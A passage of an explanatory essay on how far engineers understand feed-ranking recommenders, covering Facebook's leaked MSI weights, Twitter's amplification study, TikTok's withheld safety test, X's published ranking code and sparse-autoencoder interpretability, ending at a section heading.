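People could certainly understand EdgeRank, but it is less clear that they could understand the pipelines that came after it. Backstrom was already saying in 2013 that Facebook's ranking "only ever gets more complicated". Kuaishou's technical report describes a pipeline with hundreds of goals, for users, creators and the company, which different teams could pursue at different stages. A fix at one stage caused trouble at another, engineers patched that too, and the system became bloated. Each patch may have been readable, but quite possibly nobody understood what they all did together. Kuaishou had an incentive to criticise the old system, since the report introduces its replacement, but people who work on large, old software will recognise the problem.

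*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) points out that merging the stages can reduce engineering costs and give the whole system one objective. Merging also makes the system easier to describe, and a new engineer could probably learn OneRec's main parts much faster than the history of several hundred patches. Engineers may therefore have regained some understanding of the system's code and inputs.

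OneRec makes it harder to explain why a certain video never reached a certain user. In a pipeline with stages, an engineer can use the logs to find where the video dropped out. Retrieval may have missed it, or the ranking model may have predicted few comments. With OneRec, the reason will usually be that the network gave the video's code a low probability, and the engineer has to study the network itself to find out why. The preference-scoring network makes separate predictions for actions such as liking and watching, but only for videos that OneRec has generated.

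Some newer designs may make the codes easier to read. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses for retrieval on YouTube, with models of up to about 4.2 billion parameters, of which some 900 million are active at a time. The system starts from a language model already trained on ordinary text and adds codes for videos to its vocabulary. Half of the next round of training examples come from people's watch histories, and the other half link the codes to words, such as a video's title or topics. The model can then write text about a code when given a few examples, so an engineer could ask it what sort of video a code stands for.

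That would be more than matrix factorisation offered, though the answers might mislead. Training also gives similar codes to videos that people tend to watch together, so similar codes may reflect a shared audience more than a shared subject. Kuaishou found that embeddings based only on such behaviour matched a video about flower arranging with one about painting. PLUM's final training also teaches it to generate the codes of videos that users clicked on, weighting each click by a hand-written formula, and does not reward it for explaining its choices accurately. Even if it correctly described a video as a pasta recipe, the engineer would not know whether it chose the video because the user likes cooking or because people who watch the same football clips as the user often watch it too.

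## How well do the engineers who run a feed understand it?

The fullest public record of what engineers know about their own feed is the Facebook Papers, a large collection of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress in 2021. Journalists later obtained and named the collection. The documents describe a feed of the older, staged kind, so they contain little about newer systems such as OneRec.

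Some of the papers are also stronger evidence than others. An exchange in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* points out that most of them are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network, where anyone could write about anything, sometimes without much context. A worried note is good evidence that one employee was worried, but it doesn't show that the company had reached a conclusion.

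### Thirty points for a reshare

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. In 2020 a data scientist wrote that teams had studied the decline but "never really figured out why" it had happened.

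Narayanan pieced together the formula from the leaked documents in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In outline, it was:

MSI score = closeness to the poster × sum over all interactions of (weight × P(interaction))

As in Explore's scoring formula, a learned model predicted each probability P and people set the weights. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5 points, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

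The table shows the effect of these weights on a few invented posts. It leaves out closeness and counts every comment as 30.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with reshares at 30 | Score with reshares at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| False rumour | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| Start of a quarrel | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

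With reshares at 30, the rumour comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

Some results of the 2018 change matched Facebook's predictions. People spent less time on the platform, comments fell more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example was a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

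Peretti had a business interest, but Facebook's own data scientists came to a similar view, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80%, and that the team said it did this because of the new ranking.

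In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. In the table, this change moves the rumour from first place to last, but it moves the quarrel to first. Narayanan suspects that something similar happened on the real feed, because comments kept a high weight and divisive posts attract comments, but no published document shows whether he is right.

According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, Facebook used surveys and experiments to set the weights. One poll found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, which fits a weight of 1.5 much better than one of 30.

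Staff knew this formula, the objective and the code exactly, but they were much less sure how publishers, parties and users would respond. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

### A halved score that was still enormous

In 2019, staff discovered a much simpler fault. Facebook could demote a post it judged harmful, but not bad enough to remove, by halving its score. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the scores had no ceiling. A usual score was a few hundred (on a larger scale than the table above), but some posts scored close to a billion.

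Halving a post's score works well enough on ordinary posts. A score of 400 drops to 200, which puts the post below a rival with 300. But a post with a score of a billion still has 500 million after halving and stays at the top. Facebook would have had to halve its score 22 times to get it below 300. The demotion was therefore weakest on the posts with the highest scores, which were also likely to reach the most people.

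A chart of the scores would have revealed this fault, even to someone who didn't understand the learned model. A rule that moved demoted posts down fifty places instead of halving their scores would have avoided it. Quite possibly the people who wrote the demotion assumed that scores stayed within a normal range, and the people who wrote the scoring had no reason to keep them there. Large software often fails this way, with or without machine learning.

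### What staff could see, and what they argued about

Facebook once had an internal tool called "Understand This Post's Ranking". *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that the papers include an employee's note lamenting its loss. A tool of this kind could list how much each predicted action added to a post's score, though not why the model predicted it. That is a useful part of the answer to "why this post?" Staff can lose this information if the company stops maintaining the tool, even if the model doesn't change.

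In another document, a presentation dated 6 May 2018, the author asks "Is Ranking Good?", answers "Probably", and adds that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". The evidence in favour was that people used Facebook less as soon as the company switched ranking off. The author's concern was ranking's effect on friendship. In a feed ordered by time, a dull acquaintance's posts get in the way. A good ranking hides them, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside and comes to mean very little, and people then share fewer personal things.

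The author also saw a danger in the objective itself. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes the author's warning that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic", because problematic posts are often more engaging than others. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

Cameron and colleagues take the documents as a sign that employees found ranking too complex and incomprehensible to get right, but the presentation doesn't quite support that. Its author had a clear idea of how ranking might change friendship, and reached it by thinking about people's incentives, without needing to inspect any parameters. But the author lacked a good way to check the idea, since Facebook's usual measures would have counted the extra friends and the extra time as successes.

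### Twitter measures its own effect

Twitter came closer than Facebook to publicly measuring what its ranking did. When it introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study by a team working for the company, compared this control group of nearly two million daily active accounts with a sample of users who had the personalised timeline.

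The team collected tweets from 3,634 accounts of elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. For each party it calculated:

amplification = (share of personalised group who saw the tweets ÷ share of control group who saw them) − 1

If 10% of the control group and 15% of the personalised group saw at least one of a party's tweets, the amplification is 50%. A figure of 0% means the ranking made no difference to the party's reach.

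In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones. However, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a later experiment by outside researchers, found that the ranking favoured partisan and angry tweets.

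The team also looked at politicians one at a time and found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician. Huszár and colleagues explain how this can be consistent with the result for whole parties. For example, two parties might have two politicians each. In the control group, each politician reaches a separate 100 people, so each party reaches 200. In a personalised group of the same size, each politician reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100%. If the audiences of party A's politicians have 100 people in common, the party reaches 300 people and its amplification is 50%. If the audiences of party B's politicians don't overlap, the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%.

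Huszár and colleagues had full access to the company's data and detected a political difference in how far tweets spread, but they couldn't say why it arose. They mention that parties use Twitter in different ways, which might explain the difference, but leave the cause to further research. If anyone had written a rule favouring the right, it would have been easy to find in the code. The effect presumably came from the learned model, the behaviour of users and politicians, or both, and an experiment that only switches the whole ranking on or off can't separate them.

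### Steering without a theory

Companies don't usually need to know why a ranking change works, because they can use an A/B test to find out whether it does. Suppose an engineer wonders if comments should have a weight of 20 instead of 30 in the ranking score. She applies the lower weight for 1% of users, waits two weeks, and compares their visits, comments and time in the app with everyone else's. If the figures improve, the change goes live. She doesn't have to know which posts moved up or what the ranking model has learned about anybody. After several hundred such decisions, the feed may be far better at whatever the team measures, without anyone understanding much more about why.

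The choice of measure therefore matters. A slide in the Integrity Institute's *Trustworthy AI Ranked Feeds* gives the company's goal as "Increase X", and the company uses experiments to decide which changes go through. Senior staff don't always agree with outsiders on what X is. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer questioned Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, about an old goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", Dawn reported. He also told jurors that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommender was doing its job badly, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

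Goodrow was defending his employer, but his statement could be consistent with the old goal, since a company-wide target can change while predicted watch time stays in the scoring formula. To find out what a feed is tuned for, it would help to know which results led to the approval of past changes.

A/B tests also miss some effects, such as slow ones. Facebook ran an unusually long test and found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan points out that six months is too long to wait when testing most changes.

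Spillover can also distort a test, which works only if the control group's experience doesn't depend on what the company does to the other group. On a social network, it does. Say that 10% of posts are angry, and half the users get a new ranking. Publishers notice that angry posts now do better and write more of them. By the end, 16% of the posts in the new feed are angry, and so are 14% of those in the old one, because both groups see posts by the same publishers. The test shows a rise of 2 percentage points, but the true rise is 6. The Polish party's negative posts would also have reached Facebook users in any control group.

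Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that control users in their experiment saw posts that people with the personalised timeline had shared, so the study probably understates the ranking's effects.

The difficulty grows when a company changes many things at once. If a user gives up on an app after half a year, the company will have made many changes by then, and nobody can tell which one drove her away. Keeping a group on the old feed for years, as Twitter did, shows the combined effect of all the changes but not the effect of each one. Twitter also used the differences between its two groups to improve the ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing in response to the results.

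Some harms may be impossible to measure with experiments on individual users. If a feed damages an election, people in the control group live with the same result, as do people who have never opened the app. A company could in principle change the feed in some countries and not in others, so Narayanan's description of measuring this as "impossible even in theory" is a bit too strong. But the answer would be rough, because there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and people read posts from abroad.

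### How much control do engineers have?

Narayanan argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. A platform's behaviour comes from users, publishers and software reacting to one another, and engineers can steer it only by adjusting a few weights. Facebook applied the same formula to jokes, health advice and political news. When it raised the weight of reshares to encourage friendly conversation, it got more outrage, and its fix may have encouraged a different kind.

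He thinks the shortage of controls is partly deliberate. Engineers build few controls for favouring one kind of content over another because they want to be neutral, except towards content that breaks the rules or comes close, and prefer to leave the rest to the data.

Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, gave a similar account to the BBC in March 2026, in a report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. He called the algorithm a "black box" and said, "We have no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself." To the engineers, each video was just an ID number, and they relied on other teams to remove harmful posts.

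Ding's remark is about the learned model, and he is probably right. Nobody at TikTok could directly set what the network had learned about a particular viewer. But his team changed the system almost every week to win more users, and he noticed more "borderline" posts, which are harmful but legal, appearing after people had browsed for a while. An engineer who treats videos as numbers can't easily see that, and this difficulty came at least partly from how the company divided the work.

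Staff also sometimes predicted the harm. In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. One staff member warned that this might produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Horwitz and Seetharaman's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) quotes a slide from a 2018 presentation: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

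These warnings look better in hindsight than they could have at the time, because journalists quote the ones that came true, and a company with thousands of employees must also have produced many that didn't. The staff member who worried about emoji was right about the direction of the effect, but an executive making the decision would also have wanted to know its size.

Facebook's work on reshares is stronger evidence, because staff found a cause, changed it and measured the result. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor are friends with the original poster. Others then identified a ranking term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along the reshare chain would comment on or reshare it.

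Suppose Ana is unlikely to react to a post but may pass it to friends who will argue about it. Downstream MSI would move the post up her feed because of those later arguments. Early tests showed that giving downstream MSI less weight for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. This was one of the few controls Narayanan describes, and it worked roughly as the team intended.

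So his argument holds best for large changes whose effects depend on how people adapt. Staff had considerably more control than he allows when they could isolate one term and measure one kind of harm.

### Not knowing and not acting

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the downstream MSI change to more kinds of content. She wrote to colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz note that Facebook announced a partly similar change for political content in August 2021.

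Staff had told Zuckerberg which change would help, so nobody in that meeting needed a better understanding of the ranking model. He weighed the change against engagement. He may have reasonably doubted that results from two topics would carry over to the rest of the feed, but the reason Stepanov recorded was a concern about engagement.

In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognise them. Posts with a wide reach were more likely to fall into this group. Demoting the posts it identified cut objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. Narayanan uses this case to show how timid Facebook was, but it also shows that the engineers could reduce what users judged harmful and measure how doing so affected use of the app.

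More recent accounts describe similar decisions. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, said that his team had worked on reducing borderline posts until senior management, worried about competition from TikTok, told it to allow more of them. He remembered hearing that this was because "the stock price is down". Matt Motyl, a researcher at Facebook and then Meta until 2023, gave the BBC an internal study explaining why outrage spreads. According to the study, people react more to posts that outrage them, and the algorithms "presume that users like that content and want more of it".

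In the same report, carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain and said it had invested heavily in safety. These accounts appeared in 2026 but mostly concern earlier years. People who speak to journalists after leaving a company may also not be typical of those who stayed.

Meta also disputes that safety and profit conflict. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told a Tennessee jury that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. That could well be true over ten years, but it is little help to a team whose safety change has just lowered this month's engagement.

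A TikTok experiment from 2021 is mixed evidence. The company had changed its algorithm to stop users from getting long runs of harmful content, so it evidently knew of the danger and had a possible remedy. But it kept the old version for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed was less "sticky". *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential company document, first reported by Bloomberg, that calls this a "backtest".

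One member of the group, a 16-year-old boy, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that almost 10% broke its rules, and another 73% were within the rules but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles. The review can't show what part the videos played in his death. TikTok says it is committed to user safety.

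Companies ordinarily learn what a change does by withholding it from some users, and without a comparison TikTok might never have known whether its safety measures worked. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) reported that two US senators who wrote to the company accepted that such testing is common, but objected that it seemed most interested in the effect on engagement. If TikTok mainly wanted to protect users, obvious precautions would have been to run a shorter test on fewer people and to exempt teenagers.

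Knowledge also has to reach the person who makes the decision. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, heard while testifying in August 2026 that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety. He said this was "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If employees did this, some of them had information about the feed's effects that he did not.

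## What does X's published ranking code reveal, and what does it leave unknown?

X, formerly Twitter, chose to publish much of its ranking code, once in 2023 and three times in 2026, whereas Facebook's documents were leaked. No other major social network has made any of its recommender open source, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency* (2026). Publishing the code has not been enough to make X's For You feed understandable.

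### Four releases

Twitter first published its code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code described many separate services, with names such as SimClusters and RealGraph, and hundreds of hand-engineered features. The newsletter helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, compares the system to a city that different teams had built up over a decade. Twitter also gave the weights in its scoring formula. A reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to counted for as much as 75. But important data and the details of the machine-learning models were missing, and a critic in Fortune (2023) dismissed the release as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". (GitHub is a website where programmers share code.)

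Readers of the code still found things that Twitter had not advertised. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes a multiplier for posts by subscribers to the paid service Twitter Blue. It could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. The multiplier was plain evidence of special treatment, although the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that a higher score does not bring a proportionate rise in reach.

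Readers also noticed code that counted how often the feed served tweets from particular groups of users. Twitter soon deleted that code. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. If he means the counting code, it doesn't establish that preference, because a company might count a group's tweets to promote them or to check that a change hasn't hurt them.

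Musk had promised regular updates. Twitter made a few changes soon after the release but did not keep the code current, which Social Media Today brought up again in 2026.

In January 2026, a month after the EU fined it over transparency, X published the code of a new system. A single transformer, adapted from the language model Grok-1 made by Musk's company xAI, now did most of the ranking. X (2026) says in the README, the file that introduces the code, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", or rules of thumb. Musk wrote, "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements."

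X published the values of the weights in 2023 but withheld them from this release "for security reasons", so the January README gives a scoring formula without numbers. The release also left out the trained model and its training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social platforms, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

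Musk had promised a new version every four weeks, according to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*. The next big release came on 15 May and added more than 18,000 lines, by Bessi's count in the newsletter *Machine Learning at Scale*. It let readers run retrieval and ranking together on their own computers, using a small trained model with two transformer layers. X also published its ad-placement code and parts of Grox, its software for classifying posts, for example as spam.

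On 13 August X released far more of its ranking code, including the working weights and the filters that limit a post's reach. This made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

| Did X publish it? | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the scoring weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
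| Trained ranking model | No | No | Small version | Small version |
| Training data | No | No | No | No |

The August release also lacks the prompts that tell Grox's language models what to look for. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists other omissions: the ad auction, the software that compiles each user's history of actions, and several cut-offs for problem severity. X had replaced the cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99.

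### How a post gets its place

Most candidate posts come from two sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the viewer follows. Phoenix finds posts from other accounts by comparing embeddings, much as Instagram Explore does. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that a request gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 replace posts that fail a later check.

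Phoenix also ranks the candidates. Its transformer takes the viewer's past actions as input and makes about 60 predictions for each candidate, such as the probability that she will like, reply to or report it, and how many seconds she will spend on it.

Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation for one item in a sequence draw on the other items. X restricts this so that the calculation for each candidate post can draw on the viewer's history but not on the other candidates, a design called candidate isolation. A football clip therefore gets the same predictions whether the software evaluates it alongside other football clips or recipes.

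X scores each post in isolation from the others, so it can safely reuse the scores. It stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes the feed within that time may get posts from the same pool. Isolation also makes a prediction a little easier to explain, because the other posts don't affect it.

A scoring formula then combines the predictions. In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234. The table applies these four weights to two invented posts.

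| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.1166 |
| Post D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | −0.0004 |

Posts C and D differ only in the predicted chance of a report, which is 1 in 10,000 for C and 6 in 10,000 for D. The higher chance makes D's score negative, so the code ranks it below every post with a positive score. Outsiders now have the weights, but they can't get these probabilities without the trained model.

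Many readers at first divided 234, the size of the weight for a report, by 0.5, the weight for a like, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, not to counts of past actions. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to have any effect on the ranking. The code now includes a comment explaining the mistake. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), could lead readers to make the same mistake.

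After computing the sum, the code applies several hand-written adjustments. It multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. If an author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score and the next three keep 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked above it. Another adjustment can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and another penalises posts that resemble each other. A post's final position therefore depends on the other posts being ranked, although the predictions used to score it don't.

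A post's score also depends on whether the viewer and the author follow each other. If they do, a predicted reply to an original post can have a weight of 20 instead of 5. With the same predictions, Post C would then score about 0.27 instead of 0.09.

### Has X really removed the hand-written rules?

X says it has eliminated hand-engineered features and most heuristics, but these settings make the claim about "most heuristics" hard to accept for the system as a whole. Somebody chose the 0.75, the 25% minimum and the extra 15 points for friends. Part of X's statement may well be true, since Phoenix's ranking model learns from a sequence of past actions, as Meta's HSTU does.

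The spam filters contain more rules of this kind. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax of Onyx Digital Intelligence, traces how X checks a thread for coordinated spam. A language model reads the replies and lists the suspicious ones. Hand-written code then discards the result if the newest reply isn't on the list, if the thread's original author has already replied to the account that posted it, or if the model flagged only one post. Otherwise the software sets the flagged replies' ranking scores to zero. Bax accepts that X's statement may refer only to the ranking model.

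The code for that model is less informative without named inputs. Readers of the 2023 release could at least see which quantities engineers had thought worth measuring. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions are now moving beyond what even X's own engineers understand. The 2023 system also used machine learning to assess tweets, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds.

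Wiedemann argues that nobody at X needs to write a preference for right-wing posts into the code any more, because a model trained on engagement learns that anger keeps people on the platform. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm or refute it from the published code without the trained model. Experiments on X's political effects are a better test.

### Labels that limit a post's reach

Along with the August code, X began testing a page called Under the Hood, where users can download a report on labels that limit their reach. X said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content". The test is open to randomly chosen accounts that are at least a year old and posted ten or more times in the previous month.

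Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) shows one of these reports. ("Shadowban" is a popular term for limiting someone's reach without telling them.) X had labelled two of the author's 383 posts from July as possible spam, so it didn't recommend them to people who didn't follow the account. The report did not identify the two posts, so the author couldn't work out what had triggered the filter.

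In the published code, the label's name includes the words "high recall", which means that the filter is set to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. X applies 26 of its checks only to posts it recommends from accounts the user doesn't follow, so an author's followers may see a post that X hides from everyone else.

The report may also miss some demotions. X's code for ranking replies exempts two groups from a certain label, but not from the demotion that normally comes with it: accounts with a high internal reputation, and accounts with the grey badge X gives to governments and officials. The software can set the score of such an account's reply to zero without attaching a label, so Under the Hood has nothing to show. Onyx Digital Intelligence found this by reading the code, not by testing the tool, and only X knows how often it happens.

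### What can a reader learn from the code?

Of the five levels of understanding, the August release helps most with the code and its inputs. It exposed several policies that few people would have guessed, including the exemption for government accounts and a filter that removes some posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law. X says it will consider corrections from outsiders. Thickstun objected in early 2026 that X's releases give only a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use them for an audit. The August release partly addresses his objection, since people can now examine the weights and many of the filters.

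The weights also show what the formula adds up, which is its objective in a narrow sense, but they don't show which test results would persuade X's managers to change them.

The release reveals much less about the learned model. In the README for *Phoenix*, X describes the published code as "representative of the model used internally", with exceptions. But Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* points out that the production model has more layers and larger embeddings than the small published version, and that X doesn't say how much larger it is. Researchers can use the small version to study how such a model works, but their findings may not hold for the model that ranks people's feeds.

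A user who asks why a certain post came first can use the code to rule out some answers, such as a boost for friends' posts if the author isn't her friend. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that people give the code and their account data to a chatbot and ask what affects the visibility of their posts. The chatbot could explain the rules well, but it would not have the live model's predictions. It might therefore give a convincing but wrong explanation for a post that ranked lower because one of those predictions was 0.0006.

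The code contains no evidence about the feed's effects on people. Simulations like Lazzaroni's could now use X's real weights, but they would still need a substitute for the trained model.

X explains in a code comment that it withheld the prompts because people could use them to game the system. This worry is reasonable for a spam filter, because a spammer who had the prompt could keep rewording a message until it got through. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 release argues that gaming does not in principle justify secrecy, since companies can detect it and make their systems more resistant. X has also been inconsistent, because some of its spam classifier's instructions appear elsewhere in the published code.

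### Is this the code that runs?

Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that, without the production model, nobody outside X can confirm that the published code matches the live system. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, but reading code in advance is different from checking what runs on X's servers. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk promised in July to go further, by publishing X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" and inviting outside reviewers to confirm that it is the code in use.

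Such a review would be valuable, but it could quickly go out of date. In October Musk announced new models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. X has not explained when it will introduce them or how much they will count relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The August code already gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so a model that predicts those seconds differently could reorder feeds even if the published weights stayed the same.

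## Can interpretability methods explain what a recommender has learned?

If X published its full production model, readers could look up every number in it and still not know what most of them meant. Nobody chose their meanings, and many different sets of numbers can predict equally well, as with Cara's film ratings.

Each number also tends to stand for several things at once. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple case. Suppose software computes a shopper's embedding by averaging the embeddings of everything she has bought. If 70% of her purchases are for a dog and 30% for a baby, her embedding will be roughly 0.7 times a typical dog owner's plus 0.3 times a typical new parent's. When there are more kinds of shopper than numbers in the embedding, the kinds must overlap, so any one number rises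 and falls with several of them. Researchers call this superposition. The arithmetic is exact only for averages, but something similar seems to happen inside neural networks.

A useful explanation of one part of a recommender model would describe what activates it, such as horror films. The description should let someone predict how active the part will be for a user nobody has examined yet. If an engineer increases that part's activity and leaves the rest alone, the model should recommend more horror films.

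### Explaining from the inputs

Two older methods relate a prediction to the model's inputs without interpreting its internal numbers. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Perturbation removes or changes an input and runs the model again. Either might show that a football clip in someone's history raised the prediction for another football clip.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed, and an explanation that sounds right may not be faithful. Suppose a user has watched two football clips, and either one is enough for a high prediction. Removing either clip alone doesn't change the prediction, so someone who tests one input at a time will conclude that neither clip mattered.

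Even a faithful answer of this kind explains only one prediction. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) both point out that it does not make the meaning of the embeddings any clearer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a few active units, which people may then be able to name. Researchers first used it on language models. In the common top-K version, it processes an embedding x in three steps:

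z = W_enc (x − b)

a = TopK(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. The first step gives every unit an activation. The top-K rule keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The last step adds up the remaining units to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original embedding.

This invented example uses the embedding x = (2, 1, 0.1), four units, K = 2 and an offset of zero. For simplicity, each unit has the same weights in both tables.

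| Unit | Weights | Activation | After the top-2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

Unit 1's activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which is nearly the original. The embedding's first number, 2, is the sum of 1.2 from unit 1 and 0.8 from unit 2. If people later find that unit 1 goes with horror and unit 2 with the 1980s, they can describe this user as a horror fan with some taste for 1980s films.

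Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + γ × L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, here 0.1² = 0.01. The second deals with units that never make the top K. The first term would not train these units, so L_aux trains them to reconstruct the error the active units leave, and γ sets how much this counts. Some researchers replace the top-K rule with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them towards zero. The penalty also shrinks the useful activations, and Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, found it hard to tune.

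An engineer can also change a unit's value before the last step, which researchers call steering. Setting unit 2 to zero changes the reconstruction to (1.2, 1.6, 0). If the recommender scores films as in Cara's example, the score of a film at (1, 0, 0) drops from 2.0 to 1.2.

The training loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that when only a few units can be active, each will capture something that many users share, but they have to check whether that happens.

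### Do the names fit?

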